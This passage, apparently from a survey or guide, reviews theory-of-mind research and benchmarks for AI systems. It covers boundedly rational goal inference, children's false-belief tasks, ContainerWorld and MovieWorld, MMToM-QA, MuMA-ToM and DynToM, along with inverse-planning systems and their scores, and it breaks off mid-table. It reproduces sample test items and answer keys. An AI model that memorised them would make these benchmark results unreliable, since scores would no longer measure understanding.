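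The basic model allows for some irrationality, because the agent sometimes takes a worse action at random. In the fruit example, suppose the agent goes to the container that it believes holds its goal only 60% of the time, instead of 90%. After it leaves the orange, the apple is still 95% likely to be its goal, but the probability of the mistaken starting belief falls from 86% to 59%. The goal can therefore still be inferred with confidence when the agent is much less rational, but the mistaken belief is only slightly more likely than not.

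Random slips are a poor description of many human mistakes, though. Someone who locks themselves out has usually failed to think ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a forward model of this kind of mistake. The agent searches for a plan until it uses up a limited budget, carries out the partial plan it has found, and searches again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The budget varies at random, and very short or very long searches are unlikely.

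They tested the limited-planning model in a maze with three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors, and keys that work only once. In one case, the agent uses its only key on the first of two doors in front of a gem, before collecting the other keys it needs, and gets stuck. A model with random slips assumes that the agent has worked out the full route to every gem, so it does not easily account for the wasted key. In a pilot study with eight people, the limited-planning model's inferences correlated at 0.89 with people's average judgements, compared with 0.51 for the random-slip model.

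*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with more people and added other kinds of mistake. In a task with lettered blocks, an agent that means to spell "pear" may stack "paer" first. People recognised the misspelling, while the random-slip model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". The new model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks. The random-slip model did slightly better on some slips, and in the blocks task it also handled planning mistakes that the agent undid within a move or two.

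Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested real human behaviour by having five people steer the agent, so the true goals were known. Three-quarters of the way through each attempt, the limited-planning model ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the maze, where guessing would give 33%, and 73% of the time with the blocks, where guessing would give 20%. The sample is small, but it suggests that an observer can often infer what people want without assuming that they plan perfectly.

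A forward model that allows more kinds of mistake also allows more explanations for each action. An agent that steps out of the house and turns back for its keys may have made a slip or planned badly. Alanqary and colleagues deliberately made some explanations more likely. For example, turning back after one step looks like a slip, while turning back at the bus stop looks like poor planning. Even so, participants judged goals well but accurately described a slip they had just watched only 20% of the time.

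The limited-planning models also assume that the agent and the observer know the same things about the scene, so they leave out false beliefs about it. An agent that wastes its key at the first door may not have thought about the second, or may have wrongly believed it was unlocked. Either way, the agent almost certainly wants the gem behind them. A test writer could safely ask which gem the agent is after. To ask what the agent believed about the second door, the writer would need to show more of what it had seen.

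## Varying belief and desire independently

A test writer can avoid most of the uncertainty of inferring beliefs and desires from behaviour by stating both in the story and asking what the character will do. The writer can then vary each one separately, in a crossed design like the four-cell table about Sally's sticky marble. Psychologists who tried this with children found that a child who understands false beliefs, and also understands wanting to avoid something, can still fail badly when one story combines the two.

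### The sick kitten

In 1998 two studies, one of them by Alan Leslie and Pamela Polizzi, found that only about 38% of four-year-olds who had passed an ordinary false-belief task could predict what a character would do when she wanted to avoid something and was wrong about where it was. To check the result, Leslie, German and Polizzi tested 34 children aged four and five who had just passed a Sally-Anne task (*Belief-desire reasoning as a process of selection*, 2005).

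In the story, a girl wants to put some food in one of two boxes, but not the one with a sick kitten in it, because eating the food would make the kitten worse. The kitten then crawls into the other box. Half of the children heard that the girl saw this, and 94% of them correctly predicted that she would choose the box without the kitten. The other half heard that she was away. She should then choose the box the kitten is now in, because she thinks it is still in the first one. Only 12% of this group predicted that.

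Difficulty with belief or desire alone cannot explain such a low figure. Before predicting, the children had to say where the girl thought the kitten was, and only two of the 17 needed to hear the story again to get this right. When the girl had seen the move, only one child in 17 made the wrong prediction. If the two difficulties added up, about 18% of the children would have failed the combined question, but 88% did.

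As with Sally's sticky marble, we can't tell from the wrong answer whether a child forgot the girl's desire or her belief, since either mistake leads to the first box. The researchers could rule out simple ignorance of her belief only because they had asked about it separately.

Leslie and colleagues suggest that children first assume a belief is true and have to suppress that assumption when the belief is false. A wish to avoid something requires a similar correction, since the child first identifies the thing and then shifts attention away from it. When a false belief is combined with a wish to avoid something, the two corrections have to cancel each other out, which is harder than making either one.

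Another possible explanation is that children have trouble with the word "not". To test this, the researchers told 16 children about a boy who wants to give a bone to the dog that does not have spots. While he is away, the spotted dog and the white dog swap doghouses. All 16 children correctly predicted where he would go, but only 8 of them were right about the kitten. The dog story also has a negatively worded desire and a false belief, but a child can pick out the white dog immediately and keep track of it. A test for an AI system needs a similar control, because otherwise a low score on avoidance stories might reflect only trouble with negative sentences.

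The wording of the question matters too. When the researchers asked another 16 children where the girl would first *try* to put the fish, 13 answered correctly.

Leslie and colleagues left out the combination of a true belief and a desire to obtain something, because they thought it would insult the children. An AI test should include it, since otherwise a system that always names the object's original location gets two of the three remaining combinations right and scores 67%. Including it lowers that system's score to 50%.

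### The box and the basket

A researcher can generate many more combinations for an AI system than a child would sit through. Muchovej and colleagues did this with their stories about a box within reach and a basket about fifty steps away, a setting they call ContainerWorld. They crossed three things:

- **Beliefs.** The character thinks that each container holds apples, oranges or both, which gives nine pairs of beliefs.
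- **Desires.** The character likes both fruits, only apples or only oranges.
- **Real contents.** Each container really holds apples, oranges or both, which gives another nine pairs.

The full set has 9 × 3 × 9 = 243 stories. The character cannot see into either container, so the real contents should never affect the answer. Varying the real contents helps detect a system that answers from the facts instead of the character's beliefs, because its answer will change when the contents do.

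The right answer is usually "box". Suppose Jason likes apples and dislikes oranges. He should cross the room to the basket only if he thinks that the box holds only oranges and that the basket holds apples, with or without oranges. If he thinks both containers hold only oranges, he gains nothing by walking. Two of the nine pairs of beliefs therefore send him to the basket. Someone who likes only oranges also has two such pairs, and someone who likes both fruits has none. The basket is right for 4 of the 27 combinations of belief and desire, or 36 of the 243 stories, so a system that always answers "box" scores 85%.

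The usual correction, called balanced accuracy, is to calculate accuracy separately for the stories with each correct answer and average the two. A system that always answers "box" gets 100% on the box stories and 0% on the basket stories, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

### Scoring against incomplete rules

A balanced score is easier to interpret next to the scores of rules that deliberately leave something out. The table compares four such rules with GPT-4o, the only model that Muchovej and colleagues tested. It also includes MovieWorld, a second set of 243 stories with the same logic, in which a character at a film festival chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. Films replace fruit, genres replace apples and oranges, and waiting replaces walking. The "near" option is the box or the earlier film, and the "far" option is the basket or the later film.

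| Responder | Near option is right (207 stories) | Far option is right (36 stories) | All stories | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule, using belief, desire and cost | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always names the near option | 100% | 0% | 85% | 50% |
| Uses the real contents instead of beliefs | 86% | 22% | 77% | 54% |
| Ignores cost and guesses when the options are equal | 59% | 100% | 65% | 79% |
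| GPT-4o in ContainerWorld | 86% | 94% | 87% | 90% |
| GPT-4o in MovieWorld | 53% | 100% | 60% | 77% |

A rule that ignores desire does not need its own row. If the rule treats every fruit as equally desirable, the character never has a reason to cross the room, so the answer is always the box.

The two GPT-4o rows are calculated from the agreement figures that Muchovej and colleagues give in the conference version of their paper. In ContainerWorld, GPT-4o agreed with the "always box" rule on 74% of stories, so it answered "box" 180 times and "basket" 63 times. It agreed with the full rule on 212 stories, so 34 of its 63 "basket" answers must have been right.

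GPT-4o's ordinary score is 87%, barely above the 85% for a system that always answers "box". Their balanced scores are 90% and 50%. GPT-4o was evidently using what the character believed and liked, because it predicted that the character would cross the room in almost every story where that made sense. But the 36 basket stories cover only four situations, each repeated with nine different sets of real contents, so this is evidence about a narrow range of cases.

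GPT-4o agreed with the rule that ignores cost on 28% of the ContainerWorld stories, but this figure probably understates how closely it followed the rule. The rule gives a definite answer in only 72 of the 243 stories. In the others, the character has no reason except distance to prefer either container. If the researchers counted stories without a definite answer as disagreements, GPT-4o matched the rule in 68 of the 72 stories where it could. They probably did count this way, because GPT-4o's agreement with the rules that use only belief or only desire was exactly 0%.

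To test whether a system is following an incomplete rule, it is better to use only stories in which that rule and the full rule give different definite answers, because the other stories cannot show which rule the system is following.

### What went wrong at the film festival

In MovieWorld, GPT-4o's ordinary score is 60%, well below the 85% it would score by always naming the earlier film. Muchovej and colleagues treat the drop from ContainerWorld as a sign that GPT-4o's predictions are fragile, and suggest that the switch from walking to waiting caused the drop.

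The breakdown supports this explanation. GPT-4o made mistakes only in stories where the earlier film was the right answer, and got all 36 of the others right. On the same assumption about how the researchers counted, the two films were equally attractive to the character apart from the wait in 171 stories. GPT-4o picked the earlier film in 85 of these, about what chance would give. In the equivalent ContainerWorld stories, it picked the nearer container 144 times out of 171. So most of its mistakes came from giving the wait too little weight. It was less often wrong about what the character believed or liked, though it missed 11 of the 36 stories in which only the earlier film seemed to offer something the character would enjoy.

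Whether this counts as a failure of theory of mind is debatable. The two sets of stories are logically the same only if an 85-minute wait puts people off as reliably as a fifty-step walk. Somebody with a free evening at a film festival may not mind waiting. The answer key comes from a rule about rational behaviour, so it does not show what most people would say.

The wording of the questions may also have contributed. *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*, an earlier version of the study by Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025), prints prompts that ask which container John *would* take the fruit from, but which film screening Alex *should* go to. To make two sets of stories match, a test writer should word the question the same way in both and first check that people find the two costs comparable.

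### From actions back to mental states

The researchers also ran the test in reverse, giving GPT-4o the character's action and the real contents and asking it to infer the character's beliefs, desires or both. When they asked about only one, they told it the other. They then checked whether GPT-4o's probabilities in one world predicted its probabilities for the matching questions in the other. If a system applied the same understanding of people to both worlds, the correlation should be close to 1.

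| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds |
|---|---|
| The action, from beliefs and desires | 0.48 |
| Beliefs, from the action and desires | 0.78 |
| Desires, from the action and beliefs | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires together, from the action | 0.39 |

A different view of how inconvenient waiting and walking are could explain some of the low figures, because an action's inconvenience affects what an observer should infer from it. But this would presumably disturb inferences about beliefs as well as desires, so it does not easily explain the large gap between the two.

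The high correlation for beliefs is also less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4o did not infer beliefs by reversing its own predictions about actions. In MovieWorld, the beliefs it inferred had a correlation of only 0.03 with those that follow from its predictions by Bayes' rule. The correlation was 0.57 for desires and 0.13 for beliefs and desires together. In ContainerWorld, none of the three correlations was clearly positive. GPT-4o inferred beliefs in a similar way in both worlds. The prompt stated the real contents, so it may have used a shortcut, such as assuming that characters believe whatever is true.

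On the more lenient test, the mental states that GPT-4o inferred led it to predict the character's actual choice this often:

| Inferred state | ContainerWorld | MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 78% | 81% |
| Desires | 58% | 83% |
| Both | 56% | 89% |

GPT-4o did better on this test in MovieWorld, although its predictions there were worse. This may be partly because it predicted each film in about half of the stories, so many combinations of belief and desire would lead it to predict either choice.

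GPT-4o's score of 56% is very weak evidence of understanding. It got ten right out of only 18 questions about both states together, one for each pair of real contents and each action. Under the full rule, a system that always answered "likes both fruits" would get nine right, because that answer accounts for every trip to the box.

Generating every combination also produces questions about desires that have no correct answer. The complete list has 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 questions, each with a pair of beliefs, a pair of real contents and an action. In 45 of them, the character walks to the basket although no desire would make the walk worthwhile. For example, someone who thinks that both containers hold both fruits has no reason to cross the room. A test writer should remove these questions or allow "none of these" as an answer.

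Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks a general and consistent model of how mental states cause behaviour. The mismatch between its predictions and its inferences is good evidence for this, and the result doesn't depend on how much of a drawback waiting is, because the comparison uses GPT-4o's own predictions. The evidence covers only one model, though. They tested the May 2024 version in November 2024, using a fixed reply format that left little room for written reasoning. They expected other language models to perform similarly, but nobody seems to have published results for a newer model on the two worlds.

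The method that Muchovej and colleagues used in 2025 requires the probability that a model gives to each possible next word. Some companies do not provide these probabilities, so the researchers could not test Claude 3.5. A researcher could instead ask each question many times and count the answers, as Kosinski did with the popcorn-bag story. Counting would also avoid a flaw that Muchovej and colleagues acknowledge: their calculation overestimates the probability of words that the model processes in several pieces, such as "dislikes".

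### Changing one state at a time

A crossed design also lets a researcher compare stories that differ in one respect. Suppose Jason likes only apples, and thinks the box holds oranges and the basket holds apples. He will go to the basket. The researcher can then make three separate changes:

| Change to the story | Right answer |
|---|---|
| None | Basket |
| He thinks the box holds apples | Box |
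| He likes only oranges | Box |
| The box really holds apples, but he still thinks it holds oranges | Basket |

A system gets credit only if it answers all four questions correctly. It fails if it always names the same container or answers only according to what the containers really hold. This rule is stricter than averaging the scores, and it indicates which change the system failed to take into account.

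For a language model, the researcher has to make these changes in the text. Doering and colleagues made them inside the system. Their framework, Structured Machine Theory of Mind (SMToM), is for small neural networks that predict where simulated pedestrians are going. The network estimates each pedestrian's preferences and beliefs separately. A final component predicts the destination from these estimates and the path so far, with no other access to the pedestrian's history. The researchers can therefore overwrite one estimate, leave everything else unchanged, and see how the prediction changes.

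The 24 destinations fall into six categories, such as food, study and exercise, with four places in each. A pedestrian chooses a category according to its preferences, then a place in that category that it believes is open. Every place is open, so any belief that one is closed is false. Doering and colleagues trained the network on 2,040 walks by 15 pedestrians, then tested it on 480 new walks by the same pedestrians and 480 by pedestrians who were not in the training data.

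### Edits to desires and edits to beliefs

For desires, the researchers stopped each walk halfway and replaced the estimated preferences with a set that favoured another category. For example, they might give someone heading to class the preferences of someone looking for food. When the substitute put all its weight on the new category, the predicted probability of going there rose by about 33 to 34 percentage points on average. It rose by 14 to 15 points when the substitute was an average of the preferences the network had estimated for walks in that category. The predictions shifted in the right direction for nearly every pair of categories, and the substitution also worked for unfamiliar pedestrians.

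To vary belief, the researchers marked the pedestrian's actual destination as closed and the other three places in its category as open. The predicted probability of the original destination fell by only 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 points for new ones. The other three places gained about half a point combined.

These are very small changes. In the simulation, nobody sets out for a place they believe is closed, so a network that had fully learned this rule would reduce the probability to almost zero. The half-finished walk complicates the comparison, because the edit doesn't change the path, which still points towards the old destination. Even so, a statistically significant change in the right direction is a low standard, and a test writer should also work out how large the change ought to be.

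The statistical evidence is also weaker than it first appears, because each pedestrian contributed about 32 walks, which are not independent. When Doering and colleagues averaged each pedestrian's results before testing for significance, the fall for familiar pedestrians was no longer significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.052), though the result for new pedestrians remained significant (*p* = 0.0006).

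In a harder check, they also made the same edit to the simulated pedestrian and let it choose a new destination. Across edits to beliefs and desires, the network's first choice matched the pedestrian's in 6% to 22% of cases, and its top five included the pedestrian's choice in 33% to 47%. Picking at random from 24 places would give about 4% and 21%. The best results came from edits to desires in a version of the simulation where false beliefs were more common. When false beliefs were rare, marking the original destination as closed did not lower its probability.

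False beliefs are rare, which creates the same problem as the rare basket answers in ContainerWorld. In the main simulation, each pedestrian wrongly believes that between zero and five of the 24 places are closed. A system that always assumes a place is open would be right about 85% of the time but would never detect a false belief. The network was right about only 76% of places, but it did detect some false beliefs, with an F1 score of about 0.39 for closed places. (This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of places marked closed that the pedestrian really believes are closed with the share of believed-closed places that the network finds.) Adding training examples in which pedestrians thought up to half of the places were closed raised the score to about 0.52.

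For the same reason, overall accuracy is almost useless for judging whether the network uses beliefs. When Doering and colleagues removed the part that estimates beliefs, accuracy at predicting destinations changed by less than one percentage point. Removing the part that estimates preferences reduced accuracy much more. The researchers had built the simulation so that beliefs ruled out some destinations completely, but someone looking only at the accuracy figures might conclude that beliefs were irrelevant to the pedestrians' behaviour.

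Applying this approach to real people is harder because researchers cannot read or edit a passer-by's beliefs. Doering and colleagues suggest using disruptions with a known announcement time. If a transport service stops running at noon but the operator announces it only at one o'clock, travellers who change their route after one are probably responding to a new belief, since the service had already stopped an hour earlier. A researcher could then check whether marking the service as unavailable in a system's estimate of the travellers' beliefs changes its predictions in a similar way.

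## Asking about goals and beliefs in household activities

The food-truck and fruit examples gave an observer only a few actions to reason from. MMToM-QA (Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses longer sequences of behaviour. It has 134 simulated videos of characters searching a home for everyday objects, with an average of 36 actions per video. The test-taker gets a clip showing where the character walks and what they pass, along with a text that also describes the actions. The text lists what is inside the cupboards and appliances too, because the camera often can't see their contents.

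Each of the 600 questions offers two statements about the character and asks which is more likely to be true. The statements concern either a goal or a belief, and the other is given in the question or follows from what the character has already done and seen.

### Seven types of question

In one belief item, Elizabeth is about to open a microwave that contains two cupcakes and a plate. The test-taker must assume that she has been trying to get a water glass and decide whether she thinks there is one inside. The right answer is that she does, because otherwise she would have little reason to open the microwave. Her belief is false, so the test-taker has to set aside the contents listed in the text.

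In one question about goals, Karen opens an oven containing a cupcake and a plate, then closes it. The test-taker has to decide whether she has been trying to get a salmon or a plate. The right answer is the salmon, since she would have taken the plate if she wanted one. Answering correctly requires recognising that Karen's belief changed when she looked inside, and that she closed the door because what she wanted wasn't there.

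The table covers all seven types. The DeepSeek-R1 scores come from Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, and guessing would give 50%.

| Type | Situation and right answer | People, video and text | People, text only | GPT-4 (2023), text only | DeepSeek-R1 (2025), text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | About to open a container that holds the supposed goal: thinks it is inside | 95.8% | 96.0% | 97.0% | 92.0% |
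| False belief | About to open a container that does not hold the supposed goal: thinks it is inside | 96.7% | 95.8% | 12.0% | 50.2% |
| Belief tracking | Passed a container and has not gone back to it: thinks the goal is not inside | 100% | 81.3% | 77.0% | 72.4% |
| Goal, true belief | Ignored one object and is heading for a container that holds another: wants the second | 90.0% | 85.8% | 48.0% | 68.3% |
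| Goal, false belief | Heading for a container, wrongly thinking that a certain object is not in it: wants something else | 91.7% | 76.7% | 42.7% | 44.0% |
| Goal, updated belief | Opened a container and closed it without taking anything: wants something that was not inside | 83.3% | 65.0% | 2.7% | 45.0% |
| Goal, future actions | On a path that could lead to an object further away: wants that object | 88.9% | 68.3% | 42.7% | 48.2% |

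Jin and colleagues tested 180 people on a sample of 120 questions. With both video and text, they scored 97.5% on beliefs, 88.5% on goals and 93.0% overall. On each question, most participants agreed with the answer key. The early models did far worse. GPT-4V (2023), which can take images, scored 44.0% with video and text, GPT-4 scored 48.0% with text alone, and most of the others scored close to chance.

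The belief questions have a weakness that these averages don't show. In the first two types, the right answer is always that the character thinks the object is inside. A system could get 200 of the 300 belief questions right by assuming that people expect to find what they want in whatever they are about to open, without checking what the character has seen. Only the remaining type, belief tracking, would require it to consider the character's history.

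### Why 2.7% is worse than knowing nothing

GPT-4 scored 2.7% on the updated-belief questions, getting two of the 75 right. Random guessing would get about 37 right, so GPT-4 must have been reliably distinguishing the two options and then choosing the wrong one.

Jin and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 assumed the goal had to be something in the container that the character opened. By this rule, Karen wants the plate because the plate is in the oven. The results for GPT-4V support this explanation. It scored 48.0% on these questions from the video alone, but only 4.0% when it also had the text, which lists the contents of the containers. Knowing the contents seems to have let GPT-4V apply the wrong rule.

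Two solved examples raised GPT-4's score on the goal questions with a false belief from 42.7% to 100%, but its updated-belief score fell to zero.

People who read only the text chose the keyed answer to the updated-belief questions 65.0% of the time, compared with 76.7% for people who only watched the video. The wording may explain the gap, because a sentence saying that Karen opened and closed the oven doesn't rule out that she took something, whereas a viewer can see whether she did. The full evidence therefore supports the answer key well, but the text alone gives it less support. A text-only system that scores 80% agrees with the key more often than human readers do, but it doesn't necessarily understand people better.

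Ambiguity cannot explain GPT-4's score, though. A system that was merely unsure would score near 50%, and most human readers still chose the answer marked correct.

Newer models make this mistake less uniformly, but they still have trouble with goals. DeepSeek-R1 scored 45.0% on the updated-belief questions from text, and OpenAI's o3-mini (2025) scored 38.7%. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 (2026) scored 98.0% on beliefs and 49.7% on goals. The goal score looks like guessing, but an average over four question types can hide a consistent error on one of them. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B (2025), for example, averaged 44.7% on goals but got only 1.3% of the updated-belief questions right.

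### Helping and hindering

Goals become harder to infer when they concern another person. *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) simulates 225 household scenes with two characters, who may help each other, hinder each other or act independently. The test has 900 questions with three options each, so random guessing would get about 33% right. Each scene is split between video and text. For example, the text may contain a conversation, while the video shows what the characters do afterwards.

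If Alice's actions stop Bob from getting what he wants, she may be hindering him, or she may be trying to help but be wrong about what he wants. To make the answer clear, each question asks about one of three mental states and fixes the other two, either in its wording or through the scene:

- **Belief.** John asks where the beer is. Mary says it is on the coffee table, and he finds it there. If Mary was trying to hinder him, where is she *least* likely to have thought the beer was? The answer is the coffee table, because she meant to mislead him and told the truth by accident.
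- **Social goal.** Jessica sends Kevin to a cabinet for a magazine, and it isn't there. If she knew what was in the cabinet, she was trying to hinder him.
- **Belief about the other's goal.** David puts a book on a desk, and Sarah moves it to the coffee table. The right answer is that she thought he wanted it on the coffee table and was trying to help.

The last item is easier than it looks. One wrong option has Sarah trying to help David by moving the book away from where she thinks he wants it. The other has her trying to hinder him by moving it to where she thinks he wants it. Neither makes sense, so a system that can identify where the book ended up only has to pick the self-consistent option. The options leave out a more natural suspicion, that Sarah knew David wanted the book on the desk and moved it to annoy him.

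Shi and colleagues gave 90 of the questions to 18 people, who scored 98.9% on belief, 94.4% on social goals and 87.1% on beliefs about the other's goal, and 93.5% overall. The best model they tested without added components, Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024), scored 56.4% overall. The open model Llava 1.6 34B (2024) scored 93.6% on belief, slightly above GPT-5.4's later score of 89.7%, but only 37.2% on social goals and 27.5% on beliefs about the other's goal.

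Most of these models could infer a character's beliefs when told that the character was helping, but not when told that the character was hindering. They also tended to confuse deliberate hindering with a failed attempt to help. A system that assumes people believe what they say would show the first pattern, because that assumption holds for helpful speakers but not for deceivers. Models have since improved a great deal on these questions. In tests by Liao and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 84.7% on social goals, 82.0% on beliefs about the other's goal and 85.5% overall.

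### Systems that calculate the answer

Several research groups have combined language models with inverse planning. The probability of each action in a household is hard to estimate, since nobody can write a planner for every object and errand. These systems use a language model to estimate it.

**BIP-ALM**, by Jin and colleagues, first converts the video and text into lists of actions and simple facts, such as which object is in which container. It turns each answer option into a hypothesis about the character's goal and belief. A small language model, which the researchers trained further on 1,000 simulated videos, then estimates how probable the actions would be under each hypothesis. For Elizabeth, it estimated that opening the microwave was 1.82 times as probable if she thought the water glass was inside as if she didn't. If both beliefs were equally likely beforehand, that makes the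 right answer 65% likely.

For Karen, the overall ratio in favour of the salmon was only 1.32, or about 57%. When she opened the oven, BIP-ALM initially favoured the plate because there was one inside, although she had not yet looked. It favoured the salmon only once she closed the door. BIP-ALM therefore reached the right answer even though a fact that Karen might not have known affected its estimate.

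Using Bayes' rule does not remove the language model's own errors. BIP-ALM with Llama 2 scored 29.3% on the updated-belief questions before the extra training and 72.0% afterwards. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues found the same problem in a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B (2024), which scored 21.3% when it supplied the probabilities unaided. They then trained a small model on household behaviour and used the resulting changes in its probabilities to adjust those of the large one, which raised the score to about 76%. The untrained models therefore make mistakes in predicting how someone who wants a plate would behave on finding one, as well as in reasoning backward.

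**LIMP**, by Shi and colleagues, extends the approach to two characters. Gemini 1.5 Pro describes the actions in the video, and GPT-4o (2024) uses the text to fill in missing details, such as an object too small to recognise. For each answer option, GPT-4o lists what the character believes about the scene, whether the character means to help or hinder, and what the character thinks the other character wants. It then estimates how probable each action and remark would be. In one scene, a character who has just put a potato in the fridge tells the other where to find it. GPT-4o assigns this remark a low probability if the speaker is trying to hinder.

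LIMP scored 76.6% on MuMA-ToM. GPT-4o answering directly scored only 53.2% even when the researchers gave it the correct list of actions, so more accurate perception of the scene does not fully explain LIMP's advantage. Shi and colleagues attribute the advantage to language models being better at producing a lie that fits a given motive than at recognising one.

BIP-ALM and LIMP both rely on researchers to decide which mental states matter. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, automated this choice. **AutoToM** begins with the fewest mental states that could answer the question and looks only at the latest moment. If the answer remains too uncertain, it adds another state, such as a goal or belief, or goes back one step in time. It scores each version as

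*U* = −*H* − *α* × *n*

where *H* is the uncertainty (entropy) of the answer, *n* is the number of mental states included and *α* is a small penalty for each. In one story, a monkey damages a florist's roses without her knowledge, and the question is whether she thinks they are fresh. At first AutoToM gives each answer 50%. That is an uncertainty of 0.693, and with a penalty of 0.04 the score is −0.733, below the required −0.693. It therefore adds her goal and the fact that she has started arranging the roses, which she would hardly do if she thought they were ruined.

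In **LAIP**, by Gelpí and colleagues, the language model also generates the hypotheses about what a character wants, and ordinary arithmetic updates their probabilities. Using GPT-4 and text alone, LAIP scored 80.4% on the updated-belief questions, compared with 2.7% for GPT-4 on its own. But it barely reduced GPT-4's errors on goal questions with a false belief, where it scored only 46.6%.

Liao and colleagues' system, **PIP-ToM**, keeps a separate record of what each character has seen, heard and done. It treats a remark as evidence of what the speaker said, not as proof that the remark is true. It then adjusts the probabilities according to whether the evidence bears on a belief, a goal or a social intention. With GPT-4o, removing this last step reduced accuracy on MMToM-QA's goal questions from 90.3% to 70.5%, but lowered accuracy on belief questions by only three points.

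| System | MMToM-QA, beliefs | MMToM-QA, goals | MMToM-QA, overall | MuMA-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 88.5% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| GPT-4o alone | 55.7% | 32.3% | 44.0% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 98.0% | 49.7% | 73.8% | 85.5% |
| BIP-ALM with Llama 2 | 80.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% | 33.9% |
| LIMP with GPT-4o | 60.0% | 50.7% | 55.3% | 76.6% |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o, 2025 | – | – | 75.5% | 81.4% |
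| AutoToM with GPT-4o, 2026 rerun | 96.7% | 69.3% | 83.0% | 81.4% |
| LAIP with GPT-4, text only | – | 67.5% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B guided by a small model | 87.1% | 76.9% | 81.3% | – |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 99.7% | 91.3% | 95.5% | 94.6% |

BIP-ALM and LIMP each do well on the benchmark it was designed for and poorly on the other. BIP-ALM cannot represent helping or hindering, so its 33.9% on MuMA-ToM is no better than guessing. AutoToM is more adaptable, and in 2025 it scored close to BIP-ALM on MMToM-QA without any training on household videos.

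Small differences in the table mean little, because the researchers prepared the scenes in different ways. AutoToM's score on MMToM-QA rose by 7.5 points in the rerun by Liao and colleagues, with the same language model. GPT-4o alone scored 63.6% on MuMA-ToM when it received a text version of each scene, but 50.6% in Shi and colleagues' original test. (PDDL-Mind, a 2026 system that keeps an explicit record of the scene, scored about 88% on both benchmarks with GPT-4o.)

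PIP-ToM's scores are slightly above the human averages, but those averages come from individuals answering a sample of the questions. On 98.9% of the MuMA-ToM questions, most participants chose the right answer, so a majority vote would still beat PIP-ToM.

### What happens outside these homes

MMToM-QA covers only people looking for objects at home, a limitation that Jin and colleagues acknowledge. They plan to add desires, emotions and constraints on what a character can do. The current goal questions cover which object Karen is looking for, but not why she wants it or whether something else would do. The characters in the main test are simulated. As a check, the researchers had three people steer a character around two unfamiliar apartments and made another 120 questions from what they did. BIP-ALM kept its advantage on these questions, but the researchers had assigned the people's goals.

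Shi and colleagues list similar limits for MuMA-ToM, which has simulated behaviour, two characters and only three social goals. They want to add larger groups, settings other than homes, and videos of real people.

Later benchmarks fill some of these gaps. *MindPower* (2025) still uses household objects but includes 200 examples in which an assistant must work out an unstated goal and help complete it. For instance, someone who puts a carrot on a cutting board and starts searching is probably looking for a knife. Another 390 examples involve correcting a false belief. The survey *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) also lists EgoToM, which uses first-person video, and ToMCAT, which uses videos of children doing tangram puzzles with a robot's help. *AffToM* (2026) adds emotions and tests how they depend on what several people believe about one another as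 an interaction develops.

BIP-ALM's inverse-planning formula keeps the goal fixed, so the model could not track a change of goal. If Karen gave up on the salmon halfway through and began looking for a plate, the model would have to explain both halves of her search with the same goal.

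## Following mental states through stories and conversations

To find out whether a system would notice a change of goal like Karen's switch from the salmon to a plate, a researcher needs a longer story or conversation and questions about different moments in it. Most tests of this kind follow four steps:

1. Plan what the character believes, wants, feels or intends at each step, and what causes each change.
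2. Write a scene or a stretch of conversation for each step that shows the planned states.
3. Keep a record with one entry for each state at each step.
4. Ask what a state was before a change, what it is now, when it changed and why.

The plan is also the answer key, so nobody has to infer the character's states from the finished story. The record also needs a rule for how long a state lasts. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026), which uses a language model to label what people think during a persuasive conversation, carries a concern over to the next turn until something explicitly resolves it. For example, a customer who says that a holiday is too expensive and then talks about the weather is still labeled as concerned about the price.

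Some mental states should also stay the same from one step to the next. If every state changes at every step, a system can correctly say that a belief has changed without having tracked it.

### Five linked scenes

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this method to build DynToM, presented in *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind*. It has 1,100 social settings, each with a place, two characters and five linked scenes. Each setting has 71 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 78,100. The questions cover belief, emotion, intention and action, but not desire.

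GPT-4-Turbo wrote the plans and the scenes. Xiao and colleagues told it that beliefs influence emotions, that both influence intentions, and that all three lead to actions. In one plan, John teaches people to operate machinery at a community centre, where his colleague Beverly, who has a doctorate, teaches adult education:

| Scene | John's belief | Emotion | Intention | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
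| 1 | Beverly might think less of him | Insecure, anxious | Prove his competence | Demonstrates his expertise |
| 2 | Beverly respects his skills | Relieved, proud | Engage more openly | Suggests a new project |
| 3 | Beverly might now expect more of him | Pressured, overwhelmed | Manage expectations | Discusses his limits |
| 4 | Beverly appreciates his honesty | Content, valued | Continue being honest | Commits to openness |
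| 5 | They can reach a larger audience | Ambitious, excited | Propose a community event | Plans the event |

Each setting has 20 questions about one state in one scene. Another 16 are about whether a state changed between two neighbouring scenes and, if so, from what to what. Four are about how a state developed over all five scenes, and 31 are about causes. The wrong options come from the same plan. For a question about what John believes in scene 1, they include his beliefs in the other four scenes and his emotion, intention and action in scene 1.

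Ten graduate students answered the questions for 30% of the settings and got 77.7% right on average. The ten models tested averaged 33.0%, and the best of them, GPT-4o (2024), scored 64.0%. In the next table, "change" covers every question that isn't about a single state in a single scene.

| | People, one scene | People, change | GPT-4o, one scene | GPT-4o, change | Ten models, one scene | Ten models, change |
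|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
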